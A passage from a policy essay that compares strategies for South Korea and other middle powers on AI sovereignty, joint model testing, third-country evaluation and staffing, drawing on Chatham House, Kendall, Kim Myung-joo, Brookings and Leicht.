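A country can instead align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it offered money and energy for access to American models and data centres. This route needs the fewest technical staff, though Chatham House still advises keeping enough experts to monitor and evaluate foreign systems and to make it possible to leave the arrangement if the terms get worse. The third route is to share computing, research and purchasing with other middle powers, as the EU does. This spreads the cost, but members have to trust one another and keep their commitments.

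The last route, hedging, means using several foreign suppliers, plus national systems where independence matters most. Japan, for instance, buys American processors and cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models for its own government. Chatham House recommends reserving money and negotiating alternatives in advance so a government can quickly replace a supplier that restricts access. A ministry with a backup contract in June could have moved its work elsewhere within days.

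Hedging is more vulnerable to emigration than alignment is, because it depends heavily on specialists who can make American cloud services, European privacy tools and perhaps Chinese hardware work together. Their skills are less rare than those of frontier evaluators, but Samsung and Kakao want to hire them too. If they left, the government would probably gradually return to a single supplier, which is easier to manage.

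Chatham House gives no overall cost, and the four routes are so different that a single figure would mean little. The main weakness of the advice is its breadth. Almost anything a government might do fits one of the routes, and the best choice depends on how fast AI advances, which the paper leaves open. In fairness, Chatham House was writing for very different countries, and it concludes that none of the routes guarantees full sovereignty.

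South Korea already follows at least three of the routes at once, as a chip exporter, an American ally and a customer of several AI developers. These routes can conflict, as they did when SK Telecom lost access to Mythos over alleged ties to China. Chatham House itself warns that everyone may distrust a country that buys from all sides.

### Kendall: work together on AI security

Three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026) that a country gains influence by becoming "an indispensable partner". She wanted middle powers to invest together in parts of the AI industry where they share an advantage, following the model of a group of 13 countries that already cooperates on quantum technology. She also wanted them to combine their work on AI security, with Britain's institute sharing its research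 and experience of testing models.

Kendall left office in July, but work on the plan has continued. The Network published its guidance on automated testing that month, as she had promised. The Next Web reports in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Narayan, her former junior minister, now attends cabinet. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that the institute would help shape a shared understanding of technical standards.

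The security half of the plan is cheap for a partner country. Kendall's £500 million Sovereign AI fund is for British companies, so the partner would mainly have to pay its own testers. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how this could work for Britain and Canada. The two countries would test systems together to avoid duplicating work, Canada would adopt Britain's higher pay scale for technical staff, and a new visa and exchange scheme would let specialists work in either country.

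With that kind of help, a team of ten or twenty could do useful work. It would also cope better with departures than an isolated team, because its partners would have the same tools and could cover for it while it recruited. But Britain is also competing for these researchers. The support Kendall announced for British AI companies includes visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas for research staff.

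Kendall's plan assumes that developers will continue to give Britain early access and that Britain can share what it learns. If developers withdrew that access, Britain's partners would lose the benefit too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute can prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. Without early access, the institute could still use its methods, test open-weight models and train foreign evaluators, but it could not warn about unreleased models.

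Cooperation on testing also gives middle powers no authority over the countries that build the models. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global limits to prevent a loss of control over AI, but argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

### Kim Myung-joo: evaluate models for rivals

Kim Myung-joo, who heads Korea's institute, hopes South Korea could check whether the United States and China were keeping to any limits on AI they agreed to. Each would want to know whether the other was complying, but neither would willingly let the other inspect its most important systems. Kim told 김 that this scenario runs ahead of events, and that South Korea would first need frontier technology and the skill to evaluate it.

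He thinks AI might eventually come under controls similar to those in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Security experts in both countries have proposed nuclear-style safeguards and crisis channels for AI. The idea also has some funding. Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on middle powers and listed independent evaluation and neutral verification among their possible roles. However, the call covers many other subjects, and the full amount would fund Korea's institute for less than two years.

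Kim's proposal requires better access to models than the others do. Both governments would have to let Korean testers examine models that they might not show even to their allies, probably including the weights. Korea's institute would need a very secure facility and staff who could work in English and Chinese and were skilled enough that neither government could blame a bad result on incompetence. Kim doesn't estimate the cost, but a few dozen testers and a secure building would cost far less than a national frontier model.

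Emigration would harm this plan more than any of the others. If an evaluator who had studied a Chinese model's weights took a job at OpenAI a year later, China would have good reason to stop cooperating. The institute could require a long break before such a move, but it would have to pay people well enough to accept that condition.

South Korea's alliance with the United States, like the planned state shareholding in a frontier developer, might also make China doubt South Korea's neutrality. One answer might be to follow the nuclear treaty, under which inspectors from an international agency check compliance, so no single country has to be trusted by everyone. Kim seems open to such an arrangement, since he offered in August to take part in joint evaluations. Korean testers could then join a mixed team whose other members check their work.

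### How each strategy would fill 30 posts

Suppose South Korea funded 30 new technical posts, five times the number of evaluators its institute has now. At 200 million won each, the salaries would total 6 billion won a year, about two-thirds of the institute's 2026 budget. The table illustrates how each strategy might divide the posts. Its numbers are rough guesses based on each strategy's priorities and do not come from the strategy's supporters.

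| Strategy | Test frontier models | Defend networks and public health | Connect and replace suppliers' systems | Build industrial AI | Run secure computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences and access deals (Leicht) | 3 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Shared industrial capacity (Brookings) | 4 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| Sovereign AI through hedging (Chatham House) | 6 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Joint work on security (Kendall) | 18 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
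| Third-country evaluation (Kim) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under Leicht's strategy, most of the new staff would work at places like KISA, the internet security agency, finding and repairing security weaknesses at hospitals and power companies. The three testers would tell them which attacks to expect. The economic half of his programme would need economists and tax officials instead. Under the Brookings strategy, 13 people could contribute only a little to a joint project with Japan, so the posts would matter much less than South Korea's purchasing commitments.

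The hedging team would spend most of its time making sure that a ministry could replace one supplier's model with another's. Kendall's and Kim's strategies would both create a serious testing team. Kendall's testers would share as much as they safely could with other countries, whereas Kim's would have to keep most of what they saw secret, so he assigns a third of his posts to secure computing.

If one person could do the same kind of job for two strategies, combining Kendall's and Kim's strategies would take 39 posts, because they need nearly the same testers. Combining Kendall's strategy with hedging would take 46. These totals depend on the guesses in the table, but they suggest which pairs overlap most.

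They also understate the competition for people. Someone who can draw out a model's best performance can usually help to train one, so Brookings' builders and Kendall's testers would come from the same small group. People who test a model's hacking ability could defend a bank instead. If a tenth of the 30 left each year, the government would have to replace three people. That would be manageable if they were security engineers, but much harder if all three were frontier testers.

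### Which strategies fit together

Leicht's defences and Kendall's joint testing complement each other. Testers learn what a new model can do to a network, and defenders need to know this before criminals have a similar model. South Korea could pursue both strategies by connecting its institute with KISA, as Britain has done with its own institute and cyber agency.

Testing might also help with access. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends using Britain's strengths, including its safety expertise and AI infrastructure, as leverage, so that both Washington and the companies have an interest in keeping it supplied. It also recommends making the country resilient in case access ends. This approach combines Kendall's institute with Leicht's trade and would suit a country with something unusual to offer. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on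 AI and tech policy* (2026) says the institute gives Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy". South Korea has less of that standing, but it could combine memory chips and Korean-language testing in one negotiation.

A country can mix strategies at the national level too. Canada's UN representative, Lametti, explains in the *Canada's AI Playbook* interview that Canada has chosen to build its own AI capacity, pass targeted laws and join coalitions on particular issues rather than pass one comprehensive AI law. This lets Canada cooperate with Britain on testing without also joining an industrial project with Japan.

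The sharpest disagreement over money is between Leicht and Brookings. Brookings wants governments to commit part of their purchasing to the coalition's own products. Leicht warns that governments which protect weaker national suppliers end up forcing poor tools on their officials and companies, citing French civil servants who struggled with a state-approved substitute for Zoom. Brookings partly avoids this problem by choosing fields where control matters more than quality, and by being willing to adapt foreign open-weight models. But a hospital that buys a Japanese system would still have less to spend on an American one.

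Leicht and Brookings also disagree about how to use factory data. Leicht would use it to make American companies depend on US allies, while Brookings would use it to build products that those companies don't control. A country could do some of both, but the data would be worth less to the American companies if the builders of those products already had it, and vice versa.

Washington may not let allies combine strategies freely. South Korea, Japan and the EU have signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. In August, according to Brookings, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling recipients they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with America's. Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter. The immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led organisation, but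 the wording is broad enough to cover a separate coalition of middle powers.

Joint testing is unlikely to fall under such a rule, because the United States belongs to the Network. The rule could be a bigger problem for Kim's proposal. A South Korean government that had promised Washington not to join rival initiatives would find it harder to persuade Beijing that it was neutral, even if its testers were excellent. Training people through joint tests now could keep the option open with little extra effort, since a third-country evaluator would need the same skills.
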